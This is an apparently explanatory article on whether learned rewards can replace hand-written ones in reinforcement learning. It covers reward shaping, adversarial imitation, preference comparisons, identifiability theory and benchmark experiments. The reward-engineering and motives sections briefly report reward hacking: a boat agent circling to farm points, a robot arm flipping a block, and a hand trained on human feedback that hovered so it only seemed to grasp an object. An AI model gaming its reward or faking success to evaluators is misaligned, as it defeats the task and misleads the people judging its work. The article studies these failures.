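# Whether learned rewards can replace hand-crafted ones, and what still depends on ground-truth task rewards

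## How rewards are learned, and where the true reward can enter

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and in most applications a person has written the rule that computes it. A learned reward instead comes from data, which can be recordings of someone doing the task, examples marked as success or failure, or people's choices between two clips of behaviour. Researchers have worked on learned rewards since at least 2000, partly in the hope of sparing people the work of writing rewards by hand. It is hard to establish whether learned rewards do spare them that work, because most experiments use benchmark tasks that already have a reward, and that reward can leak into the procedure at several points.

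### Policy, reward and return

A toy problem called Hungry Thirsty can illustrate the basic terms. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) used it to observe how experts write rewards. The agent moves on a 4×4 grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls blocking some of the paths. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the aim is to spend as many of them as possible without hunger.

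A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, for instance "if thirsty, walk to the water and drink; otherwise walk to the food and eat". The reward function assigns a number to each step: here, 1 if the agent is not hungry and 0 if it is. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so an agent that stays fed for 120 of the 200 steps earns a return of 120. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ per step:

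G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a meal ten steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, of its full reward. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, and it receives no other information about what the designer wants.

The ground-truth reward is the score that defines success at the task. In Hungry Thirsty, it is the number of steps on which the agent is fed. In a benchmark, it is the reward that comes with the environment.

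### Reward engineering

Ground-truth scores are often sparse. A robot that gets 1 for a finished job and 0 for everything else may try for a very long time without ever getting a 1. Designers therefore write denser rewards that also give credit for progress, which is called reward shaping. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward for the walker, a standard simulated robot, as a combination of a bonus for staying up, a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for effort. Designers mostly set the relative weights by trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy, watch what it does, change the reward and train again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

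People often design the wrong reward even for a tiny task. The same researchers gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour each to train a Hungry Thirsty agent, and 53% submitted a reward whose optimal policy did not do the task. One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty (reward 1), worst to be both (−1), and better to be hungry only (0.3) than thirsty only (−0.35). The optimal policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each of the numbers looks sensible.

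The reason is that a trip to the food can earn less than standing at the water. When the two are nine steps apart, the widest placement on this grid, a trip earns 0.3 per step on the way out, 1 per step for perhaps ten steps of eating, and, once the agent is thirsty, −1 per step on the way back. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, and even that assumes better than average luck, since the agent can get thirsty on the way out. Standing at the water for the same 28 steps earns 8.4. Most participants (83%) had likewise ranked the states by how good each one seemed, and few mentioned what the agent would accumulate over time.

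A reward that works can also stop working when someone changes the algorithm's settings. In separate computational experiments by Booth and colleagues, agents trained with one reward collected between 86,653 and 101,922 points of true reward over training when the discount factor γ was 0.8, but between 4,965 and 20,234 when it was 0.99. Flawed rewards also appear outside toy grids. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to published rewards for self-driving and found flaws in nearly all of them.

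Reward hacking is the usual term for scoring high on the training reward while failing at the intended task. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20% more than human players. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. The formula lacked two conditions that are obvious in hindsight: that the red block's top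 face should be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face should line up with the top of the blue block.

Language models now do much of the drafting of reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of systems that automate the writing and revision of rewards, describes how one of them, Eureka, handled a task in which a robot arm presses a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and Eureka trained a policy on each. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded. Eureka then sent the best reward back to the model for revision, along with statistics from training. This removes much of the human effort, and the paper reports that such rewards typically far outperform human-written ones. But Eureka picks the best reward using the benchmark's own score, so it still needs a ground-truth reward. Some rival systems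 instead use a vision-language model's judgment of frames of the robot's behaviour. Rewards for programming tasks also still require design work. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, lists misaligned proxies, sparse rewards and unstable ways of combining several rewards among the common failures.

### Three motives

People give different reasons for learning a reward, and a result that supports one of them may leave the others untouched.

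The most common reason to learn a reward is to save labour. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) write in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that for many real tasks a correct reward is tedious or impossible to design, while a demonstration is often easy and cheap. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) open *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* with much the same claim. Evidence for it has to compare the hours spent on demonstrations, labels and tuning for the learned reward with the hours saved on drafting a reward by hand and retraining. Language models that write reward functions have reduced the time hand-crafting takes.

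A more ambitious reason to learn rewards is to train agents on tasks for which nobody knows how to write a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that function, though most people can recognize a scrambled egg. A method that uses a ground-truth reward during training cannot be applied to such tasks, because no such reward is available. Success on a benchmark with a ready-made reward is at best indirect evidence that a method would work on them.

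The last reason is to avoid the harm that a misspecified reward can do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, made with certain training situations in mind. In a new situation, such as unfamiliar terrain, the same formula may lead the agent to do something the designer never wanted. OpenAI proposed demonstrations and human feedback as remedies for the circling boat. Krakovna and colleagues note that feedback can help because judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it. But they also describe a simulated hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to grasp it, which shows that learned rewards can be hacked too. A learned reward therefore reduces harm only if it fails less often or less badly than the formula it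 replaces, and an average benchmark score does not show whether it does.

### Learning from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to use demonstrations, involves no reward. It trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, as in supervised learning. Its errors compound because a small mistake takes the agent to a state that no demonstration covers, where the next prediction is worse. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so, and then trains a policy on that reward. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the method needs a further rule for choosing one.

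*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced a more direct method, adversarial imitation, which trains two networks against each other. The policy acts in the environment, and then a classifier, called the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's. The policy receives a reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's, improves a little, and the cycle repeats.

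Let D(s,a) be the probability, according to the discriminator, that action a in state s came from the expert. Two formulas for the reward are common:

r₁(s,a) = −log(1 − D(s,a))

r₂(s,a) = log D(s,a) − log(1 − D(s,a))

The first is the form of Ho and Ermon, who write it the other way round, as a cost log D with D standing for the probability that the pair is *not* the expert's. The second comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). With natural logarithms the two behave like this:

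| D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

For an ideal discriminator, r₂ is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the expert visits the pair to how often the current policy does. It is positive for pairs the agent visits less often than the expert and negative for those it visits more often. Once the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere and both rewards are flat. The discriminator's output is then more a training signal than a lasting description of the task, because it no longer distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

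The difference in sign matters, as a three-state example in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows. The expert walks from the first state to the second and from there to the goal, where the episode ends. A dawdling agent walks to the second state, returns to the first, and then follows the expert's path to the goal. An ideal discriminator assigns D = 1/2 to the step from first to second, D = 2/3 to the step into the goal, and D = 0 to the step back, which the expert never takes. With r₁ and γ = 0.99, the expert's path earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10, or about 1.78, while the dawdling agent's path earns about 2.44. Since r₁ is never negative, every extra step before the end adds either a positive reward or none.

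The form r₂ penalizes the step back heavily, but it is also biased. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode quickly to avoid more of them. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that a user needs some knowledge of the true reward to choose the right formula. They address this by having the discriminator learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, which earlier methods had implicitly set to zero.

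### Learning from examples of success and failure

When full demonstrations are too difficult to collect, pictures or recordings of finished work may be enough to learn a reward. *Reward Learning*, a set of course notes by Liu, describes training a classifier c(s) on successful and unsuccessful states to estimate the probability of success, then using c(s) or log c(s) as the reward. This requires less from people than giving a demonstration, since someone who cannot steer the robot can still photograph a tidy table.

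Its weakness is that the policy is trained to reach states with a high score, whether or not they are successes, and a classifier can be confidently wrong about states unlike any in its training set. The standard remedy is to keep adding the states the policy visits to the training set as failures and to retrain the classifier, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples in each batch. The procedure then resembles adversarial imitation, and Liu warns that it can be unstable in the same way.

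### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to put a number on either. The method of Christiano and colleagues shows a person two clips of one to two seconds each and asks which is better. A network r̂ assigns a reward to every step. The sum over a clip, R, predicts the person's choice through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

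P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose the network gives the three steps of clip A rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and those of clip B 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^0.5), or about 0.73. If the person chooses A, the training loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is about 1.31, and training changes the network's rewards more. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the probability from 0.73 to about 0.71.

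While the policy trains on r̂, the researchers keep collecting comparisons between clips of its current behavior. When they instead collected all comparisons at the start, the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

### Six points of entry for the true reward

A study may describe its method as working without a reward function and still use one. There are six places to look.

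1. Production of the demonstrations. Researchers seldom have a human expert at a benchmark, so they train a policy on the ground-truth reward and record it, as Ho and Ermon did. Nine years later Chirra and colleagues were still recording their ten demonstrations per task from a policy that reinforcement learning had trained.

2. Production of labels or rankings. A simulated labeller adds up the ground-truth reward of two clips and names the higher one. A benchmark's own success flag can label the examples for a success classifier in the same fashion.

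3. Signals from the environment. Many simulated robots' episodes end when the robot falls over. With a reward that is always positive, the agent then learns to stay upright whatever the demonstrations contain. Christiano and colleagues recognised such endings as a "subtle source of supervision" and removed them. Orsini and colleagues found that on tasks with variable episode length −log(1 − D) did much better than its rivals, and that the advantage vanished once they corrected for the endings.

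4. Hand-written terms beside the learned reward. Some methods add the task's sparse reward to an imitation reward to guide exploration. A bonus for staying alive or a penalty for effort, added to steady the training, brings in the same kind of knowledge in smaller doses.

5. Choice of settings and checkpoints. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents and ranked the configurations by return on the environment's reward. Their agents never saw that reward, but the advice about which settings to use depends on it. Chirra and colleagues avoided this in their search for new reward formulas by ranking candidates on how closely the resulting behaviour matched the expert's.

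6. Final evaluation. The researchers run the finished policy and report its ground-truth return.

These uses of the true reward do not all matter equally. In the first two, it replaces a person who could in principle have given the demonstration or the label. It may not be a fair substitute, and Orsini and colleagues concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones. Through endings, added terms and tuning, the true reward supplies information beyond the demonstrations or labels, and someone with a new task would have to find that information elsewhere.

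Final evaluation differs from the other five uses of the ground-truth reward because it does not affect the policy. Without the reward at that stage, researchers would have the same policy but would not know how good it is. Removing the reward from any other use would probably change the policy or prevent one from being learned. A study can therefore score its results on the true reward and still fairly claim to have trained without it.

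The distinction holds only if the score does not influence any later choice. A researcher who sees a poor result, changes the discriminator's learning rate and runs the test again is using the score for tuning, and so is one who trains ten policies and reports the best. Papers do not always report how often this happened.

The ground-truth reward can also be a poor measure of behaviour. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but the two human raters found all nine unnatural. Two policies that the researchers scripted by hand scored about as well by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking on the spot. For behaviours with no benchmark reward, such as the backflips that Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot, the only test is for people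 to watch.

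## What demonstrations and comparisons can reveal about a reward, in theory

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which ones do when the environment has finitely many states. Let R list the reward of each state, and let the matrices P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's policy π and under action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

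(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the demonstrator's expected return from each state. The inequality therefore requires that no other action would lead, on average, to states with a higher expected return. If R is zero everywhere, or any other constant, the left side is zero and any behaviour is optimal.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the rewards that fit the demonstrations, one under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by as much as possible. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it is a convention and adds no evidence about what the demonstrator wanted.

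Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states differ only in unit and baseline, so agents with either one behave the same in every environment. Ambiguity causes problems when rewards make the same behaviour optimal in the observed environment but different behaviour optimal in others.

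### Two explanations of a walk down a corridor

Suppose an agent starts in cell 3 of a five-cell corridor, and a flag marks the goal in cell 5. Each episode lasts four steps. On each step the agent moves left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. The demonstrator goes right four times, so it reaches the flag on the second step and stays there.

One possible explanation is a reward of 1 for every step that ends at the flag. Another is a reward of 1 for every move to the right, including pushes against the wall. The demonstrator gets the highest possible return under both rewards, 3 under the first and 4 under the second. The table also includes a third candidate and the results of moving the flag to cell 1.

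| Reward | Flag in cell 5, always right | Flag in cell 5, always left | Flag in cell 1, always right | Flag in cell 1, always left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step at the flag | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 per move right | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 per step in cell 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

When the flag is on the left, an agent trained on the reward for moving right collects the maximum reward of 4 but never reaches the flag. An agent trained on the reward for cell 5 also never reaches it, so even "reward the goal" is ambiguous unless someone specifies whether the goal is the flag or the place. More recordings from the original corridor would not help identify the intended reward, because the demonstrator would behave identically under all three.

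### Potential-based shaping

One family of changes to a reward never affects the best behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied rewards of the form

r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where s' is the next state and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. Let the corridor episode run forever with γ = 0.9, and set Φ to 10 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. Entering cell 4 now earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving it one step later costs 10, which the discount reduces to 9, so the visit gains nothing. The cancellation requires that the episode continue indefinitely or that the potential be zero in the state where it ends. A time limit that stops the agent in cell 4 would leave it with the bonus.

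Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding potential terms can make the best policy worse under the original reward in some environment. The reward for moving right is such a change. Without discounting, potential terms cancel over any round trip, but an agent that steps right and then back earns 1 for moving right, even if it never reaches the flag.

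Potentials become less harmless when the reward depends only on the state and action, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), show. They consider a demonstrator who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its actions, a measure of how varied they are. Such a demonstrator takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes the observed policy π optimal with v as its value function, the expected return from each state including the entropy bonus:

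f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s')

T(s'|s,a) is the probability of moving to s' from s after action a. The five-cell corridor has ten rewards, one for each cell and direction. The policy provides only five independent probabilities, so it leaves five numbers undetermined, one for each cell.

The last term contains the transition probabilities T of the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. If the floor becomes slippery, T changes, the terms in v no longer cancel, and the learned reward may favour the wrong actions. The theorem assumes that the learner knows γ, λ and T, and that the demonstrator solves the entropy problem exactly. Nobody knows the value of λ for a human demonstrator, and it may not exist.

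Under these assumptions, a constant reward can no longer explain every behaviour, because an agent with a constant reward would choose all actions equally often. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the constant-reward example has given the false impression that identification is always impossible. But the potential remains undetermined, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no estimator can determine it, because two rewards that produce the same policy also produce the same data. The note describes two normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, that resolve the ambiguity by assumption, as Ng and Russell's rule does.

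### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked what a learner could know about the reward from unlimited data of each kind. Their setting has finitely many states, which the learner observes fully, and data that follow the assumed model exactly.

| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined |
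|---|---|
| The optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in this environment |
| The choices of a noisily rational demonstrator | Potential shaping, and any shift of reward between possible next states that keeps the average |
| Frequencies of choices between clips of any length | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Frequencies of choices between whole episodes | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable steps |
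| Error-free rankings of clips | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments much more |

A noisily rational demonstrator makes mistakes that lose a lot of return less often than mistakes that lose little. In one common model, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its expected return. The frequency of mistakes in each cell would distinguish the two explanations of the corridor. With γ = 0.9 and no end to the episode, a move left under the flag reward lowers the return by 1.90 in cell 4 but only 0.73 in cell 1, where the agent bumps into the wall. The model therefore predicts moves left 13% of the time in cell 4 and 33% of the time in cell 1. Under the reward for moving right, every move left lowers the return by 1, so the model predicts moves left 27% of the time in every cell.

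The inference works only if the learner correctly models people's mistakes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely right. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, and behavioural research contradicts both assumptions. Inferring the reward and the pattern of mistakes together is also hard, because the same behaviour can fit different combinations of the two. Someone who takes a long way home may like the view or may be lost. Skalse and Abate describe impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), which show that degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation.

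Synthetic demonstrations fit the theory better than human ones because a policy trained by reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus is close to the demonstrator these theorems assume. The assumptions are therefore most realistic in benchmark experiments where the demonstrator was already trained on the true reward.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the learner stays in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues show that nearly every kind of data in the table is enough to find an optimal policy there; the main exception is error-free rankings. The ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. Suppose a step leads to dry or wet floor with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 11 and −9, so the demonstrator would make the same choices under either pair. If the floor in the new environment is dry 90% of the time, the first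 pair still averages 1, but the second averages 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can take any average value wherever the transition probabilities differ, which includes the common case of training in a simulator and deploying on a robot. The proof assumes that rewards may depend on the next state.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as imitation

Ho and Ermon asked what policy results from learning a reward with inverse reinforcement learning and then training on it with reinforcement learning. They use a cost c(s,a), which is a reward with its sign reversed.

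They first describe each policy by its occupancy measure ρ(s,a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. A policy's expected cost is then the sum of ρ(s,a)c(s,a) over all state-action pairs. Without discounting, the demonstrator in the four-step corridor moves right once in cell 3, once in cell 4 and twice in cell 5. Multiplying these counts by the rewards gives a total of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 for the moving-right reward and 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 for the flag reward. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so finding the right ρ also identifies the right policy.

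Inverse reinforcement learning then looks for a cost that makes the expert cheap and every alternative expensive:

maximise over c: −ψ(c) + min over π [−H(π) + Σ ρ_π c] − Σ ρ_E c

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure, and ψ penalises costs that the designer considers implausible. Reinforcement learning finds the policy that minimises −H(π) + Σ ρ_π c, where c is the selected cost.

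Ho and Ermon prove that this cost and this policy form a saddle point: neither can improve its side of the objective while the other stays put. Exchanging the order of the maximum and the minimum therefore leaves the solution unchanged. After the exchange, the inner problem is to find the worst cost for a given policy. Its value is ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E), where ψ*(x) is the largest value of Σ x c − ψ(c) over all costs c. This gives their Proposition 3.2:

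RL(IRL(π_E)) = the policy that minimises −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E)

The cost has dropped out, and what remains is a measure of how far the learner's visits are from the expert's.

The corollary covers the case where ψ is constant, so that every cost function is equally acceptable. Suppose the learner's occupancy measure exceeds the expert's by 0.01 at some state-action pair. A cost of 1,000 on that pair adds 10 to the objective, and a cost of a million adds 10,000. Because the cost has no upper limit, the objective is finite only if the two occupancy measures agree everywhere. With no restriction on the reward, the two-stage procedure therefore reproduces the expert's state-action distribution, and with it the expert's policy.

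The corollary assumes finitely many states and actions, exact knowledge of ρ_E and exact optimisation. In practice the learner has only a few recordings, and in a large environment most state-action pairs never occur in them, so matching them exactly would mean avoiding every unrecorded pair. Ho and Ermon therefore choose a ψ that gives a softer comparison, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the discriminator estimates in adversarial imitation. Leaving aside any entropy bonus, the optimum is still the expert's own distribution.

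No term in the formula refers to the task. The learner finds out what to do from the expert's behaviour and the restrictions in ψ, and its own trials reveal only how the environment responds. If researchers trained the expert on the true reward, that reward has already determined which behaviour the learner will copy. Their experiment can still show that the learner needs few recordings, but not that it would have managed without the reward, unless a person could have given equally good demonstrations.

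Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a related equivalence in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Any set of policies that behavioural cloning might fit by maximum likelihood can be converted into a set of rewards by setting r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) for each policy π, where β is the weight on entropy. If these logarithms are bounded, inverse reinforcement learning over the rewards has the same solution as cloning over the policies, even with finite data. This is Cao and colleagues' formula with v set to zero, and the reward it gives only restates the cloned policy.

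### What comparisons add

Comparisons can include bad behaviour, and they record which behaviour is worse. Suppose two clumsy agents try the corridor with the flag in cell 5. Agent A goes right, left, right, right and ends at the flag, for a true return of 1. Agent B goes left, right, left, right and never reaches it. A learner that copies A also earns 1. If a person instead judges that A did better than B, both the flag reward and the reward for moving right fit that judgement, and a policy trained on either goes straight to the flag and earns 3.

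The learner can surpass both examples because the comparison indicates a direction of improvement, which reinforcement learning can follow past the better example. This depends on the reward generalizing correctly beyond the examples. A single comparison is consistent with many rewards, some of which would lead the learner in a different direction.

A better choice of clips narrows down the possible rewards. Agent C goes right, right, left, right, so it is at the flag twice, while A was there once, but both moved right three times. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose C over A half the time if the reward is for moving right, and e²/(e² + e), or 73%, of the time if it is for being at the flag. Asking enough people would therefore distinguish the two rewards, which error-free demonstrations in this corridor never could.

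Choice frequencies do so well in the table because the probability of choosing one clip over another depends on the difference between their returns, so it measures how much better one clip is. The result of Skalse and colleagues requires unlimited answers, errors that follow the choice model exactly, and clips of different lengths, including comparisons of a single step with an empty clip. If all clips had the same length, comparisons could not reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. Real labellers answer a limited number of questions, and their errors may not follow the model.

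Comparisons reveal less when the person making them never errs. Someone who always ranks outcome X above Y and Y above Z might value them at 10, 9 and 0, or at 10, 1 and 0. An even chance of X or Z is worth 5 on average in both cases, so a certain Y is better than the gamble if Y is worth 9 but worse if Y is worth 1. A learner that knows only the ranking can't determine which option to choose, and it will face such choices in an environment with chance events.

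Demonstrations alone can also permit improvement if the learner knows enough about the reward. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, look for a policy that does at least as well as the expert under every cost in a chosen class. Suppose the class consists of weighted averages of collisions and delay, with nonnegative weights. A policy with fewer collisions and less delay than the expert then meets the requirement and improves on the expert. If the weights can also be negative, any departure from the expert's totals is worse under some cost in the class, so the learner can only match them. The improvement therefore depends on the designer's knowledge that collisions and delay are bad. The guarantee also assumes that the true cost belongs to the class, which can't be checked if no one can write down the task's reward.

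A learner can also improve on a noisily rational demonstrator by inferring the reward from the demonstrator's behaviour and then optimising it without an entropy bonus. The resulting policy omits the demonstrator's mistakes. This gain, too, depends on correctly identifying which actions were mistakes.

### Narrowing the answer

The negative results above mostly concern a single environment and an unrestricted reward. Changing either condition can reveal much more about the reward. If the reward may depend only on the state, the reward for moving right is ruled out because it depends on the action, but the reward for cell 5 remains possible. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which such action-independent rewards are identifiable.

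A second environment often reveals more. One recording with the flag in cell 1 rules out both wrong explanations. Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments and watch the demonstrator in each. If the learner can choose any transition probabilities, it can recover a state-based reward up to unit and baseline from a number of environments that grows only logarithmically, unless the true reward is constant. Cao and colleagues can recover their entropy-seeking demonstrator's reward up to a constant from only two environments, or from one environment with two discount factors, provided the two cases differ enough. They warn that if the two cases give nearly redundant equations, small errors in the estimated policy can produce large errors in the reward.

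A user may also not need to identify the reward fully. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward transfers to new environments when the transition matrices of the training environments are linearly independent, even if the reward is only partly identified.

All of these results require the demonstrator to have the same reward and behave as the model assumes in every environment. An experimenter can vary the environment by rebuilding a mouse's maze, and a driver can take several routes. Amin and Singh noted that earlier work had mostly used data from a single fixed environment, where these guarantees do not apply.

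### When reward-based imitation beats cloning

Learning a reward, even an ambiguous one, may produce a better policy than cloning, partly because a reward can be simpler than the behaviour it produces. For example, three weights might describe how much a driver cares about progress, distance from other cars and smoothness, while the right steering angle depends on the road and the surrounding traffic.

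Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights and the excess divergence between the learner's and the expert's trajectories both shrink in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. Earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank as 1/√n, so halving them took four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Cloning already had a 1/n guarantee, so the new result removes an apparent disadvantage of inverse reinforcement learning. That leaves inverse reinforcement learning preferable when a few reward weights explain the expert and the policy is hard to describe directly, and cloning preferable when the policy is simple and no reward of this form produces it.

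The theorem requires that different weights produce different behaviour and that the learner can find the best entropy-regularised policy for any candidate reward. It still applies when no reward in the class explains the expert's behaviour, but the learner then approaches only the closest imitation the class allows. It does not cover neural-network rewards. The features may be pretrained representations or hand-designed reward terms, but if they are hand-designed, someone has already done part of the reward engineering.

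Reward-based imitation has a further advantage when the learner cannot copy the expert. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot recognise the hand gestures that human drivers respond to. Such a learner must make some mistakes, and it has to act in the environment to find out which ones are serious. Cloning never provides this information, and its losses can grow with the square of the episode's length.

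Espinosa-Dice and colleagues first propose an algorithm that compares every pair of available policies. It needs few demonstrations, but it requires known transition probabilities and is infeasible for neural networks. They then use a lower bound from earlier work to show that efficient learning is impossible in general. In some tasks of H steps, any algorithm may need a number of queries proportional to 2^H, about a million for 20 steps, even if it can query the expert for the value of any action.

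Their second algorithm avoids this under extra assumptions. It places the learner in states from the expert's recordings and improves the policy from there, so it does not have to discover those states by itself. With unlimited expert data, the expert's advantage over the learner is at most

Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|ℛ| / n)

where n is now the number of training rounds and |ℛ| the number of candidate rewards. The term ε_Π measures how far the best improvement available to the learner falls short of the best improvement possible with any action. With 100 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε_Π = 0.1, this costs at most 10 points out of 100. The second term comes from imperfect reinforcement learning, and keeping it to another 10 points requires ε = 0.001. More training reduces the last two terms but not the first.

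A simulator can start an episode in any recorded state, but someone usually has to move a physical robot into that state. ε_Π is hard to determine in advance because it is the worst case over all policies and rewards in the chosen classes. The theorem doesn't require the values of the true reward during training, but it assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. A researcher can check this on a benchmark by looking at the reward, but the designer of a new task has to use judgement.

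## Experiments whose demonstrators were trained on the true reward

The duality result implies that imitation through an unrestricted learned reward reproduces the expert's behaviour, so how to interpret an imitation experiment depends on where its expert came from. Orsini and colleagues describe testing only on synthetic demonstrations as very common.

### Ho and Ermon's nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested adversarial imitation on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic problems with few variables, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The other six ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and ranged from an arm that reaches for a target to a walking humanoid with 17 controls.

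Each task came with a true cost function from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments. Ho and Ermon first trained an expert on that cost with TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. They then recorded the expert and kept about 50 state-action pairs from each recording. The learners received these pairs but not the true cost. Ho and Ermon ran adversarial imitation, behavioural cloning and two older methods that pick the cost from a restricted class, and scored every policy on the true cost. The table gives the average returns for five tasks with the smallest number of recordings they tried.

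| Task (recordings) | Random policy | Cloning | Adversarial imitation | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (4) | −43 | −11 | −67 | −4 |
| HalfCheetah (4) | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper (4) | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Ant (4) | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid (80) | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

Adversarial imitation matched the expert on Hopper, a one-legged robot, using four recordings that contained only about 200 state-action pairs in total. A policy cloned from the same recordings did little better than random actions. On Reacher, a robot arm, cloning was clearly better than adversarial imitation with four recordings and still better with 18.

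Cloning did poorly partly because the recordings were thinned. Kostrikov and colleagues, who copied this set-up and kept every twentieth step, write that thinning is meant to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with adversarial imitation when given full recordings. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019), which reused Ho and Ermon's demonstrations, reports that cloning matched the expert's performance with ten trajectories, but usually not with one.

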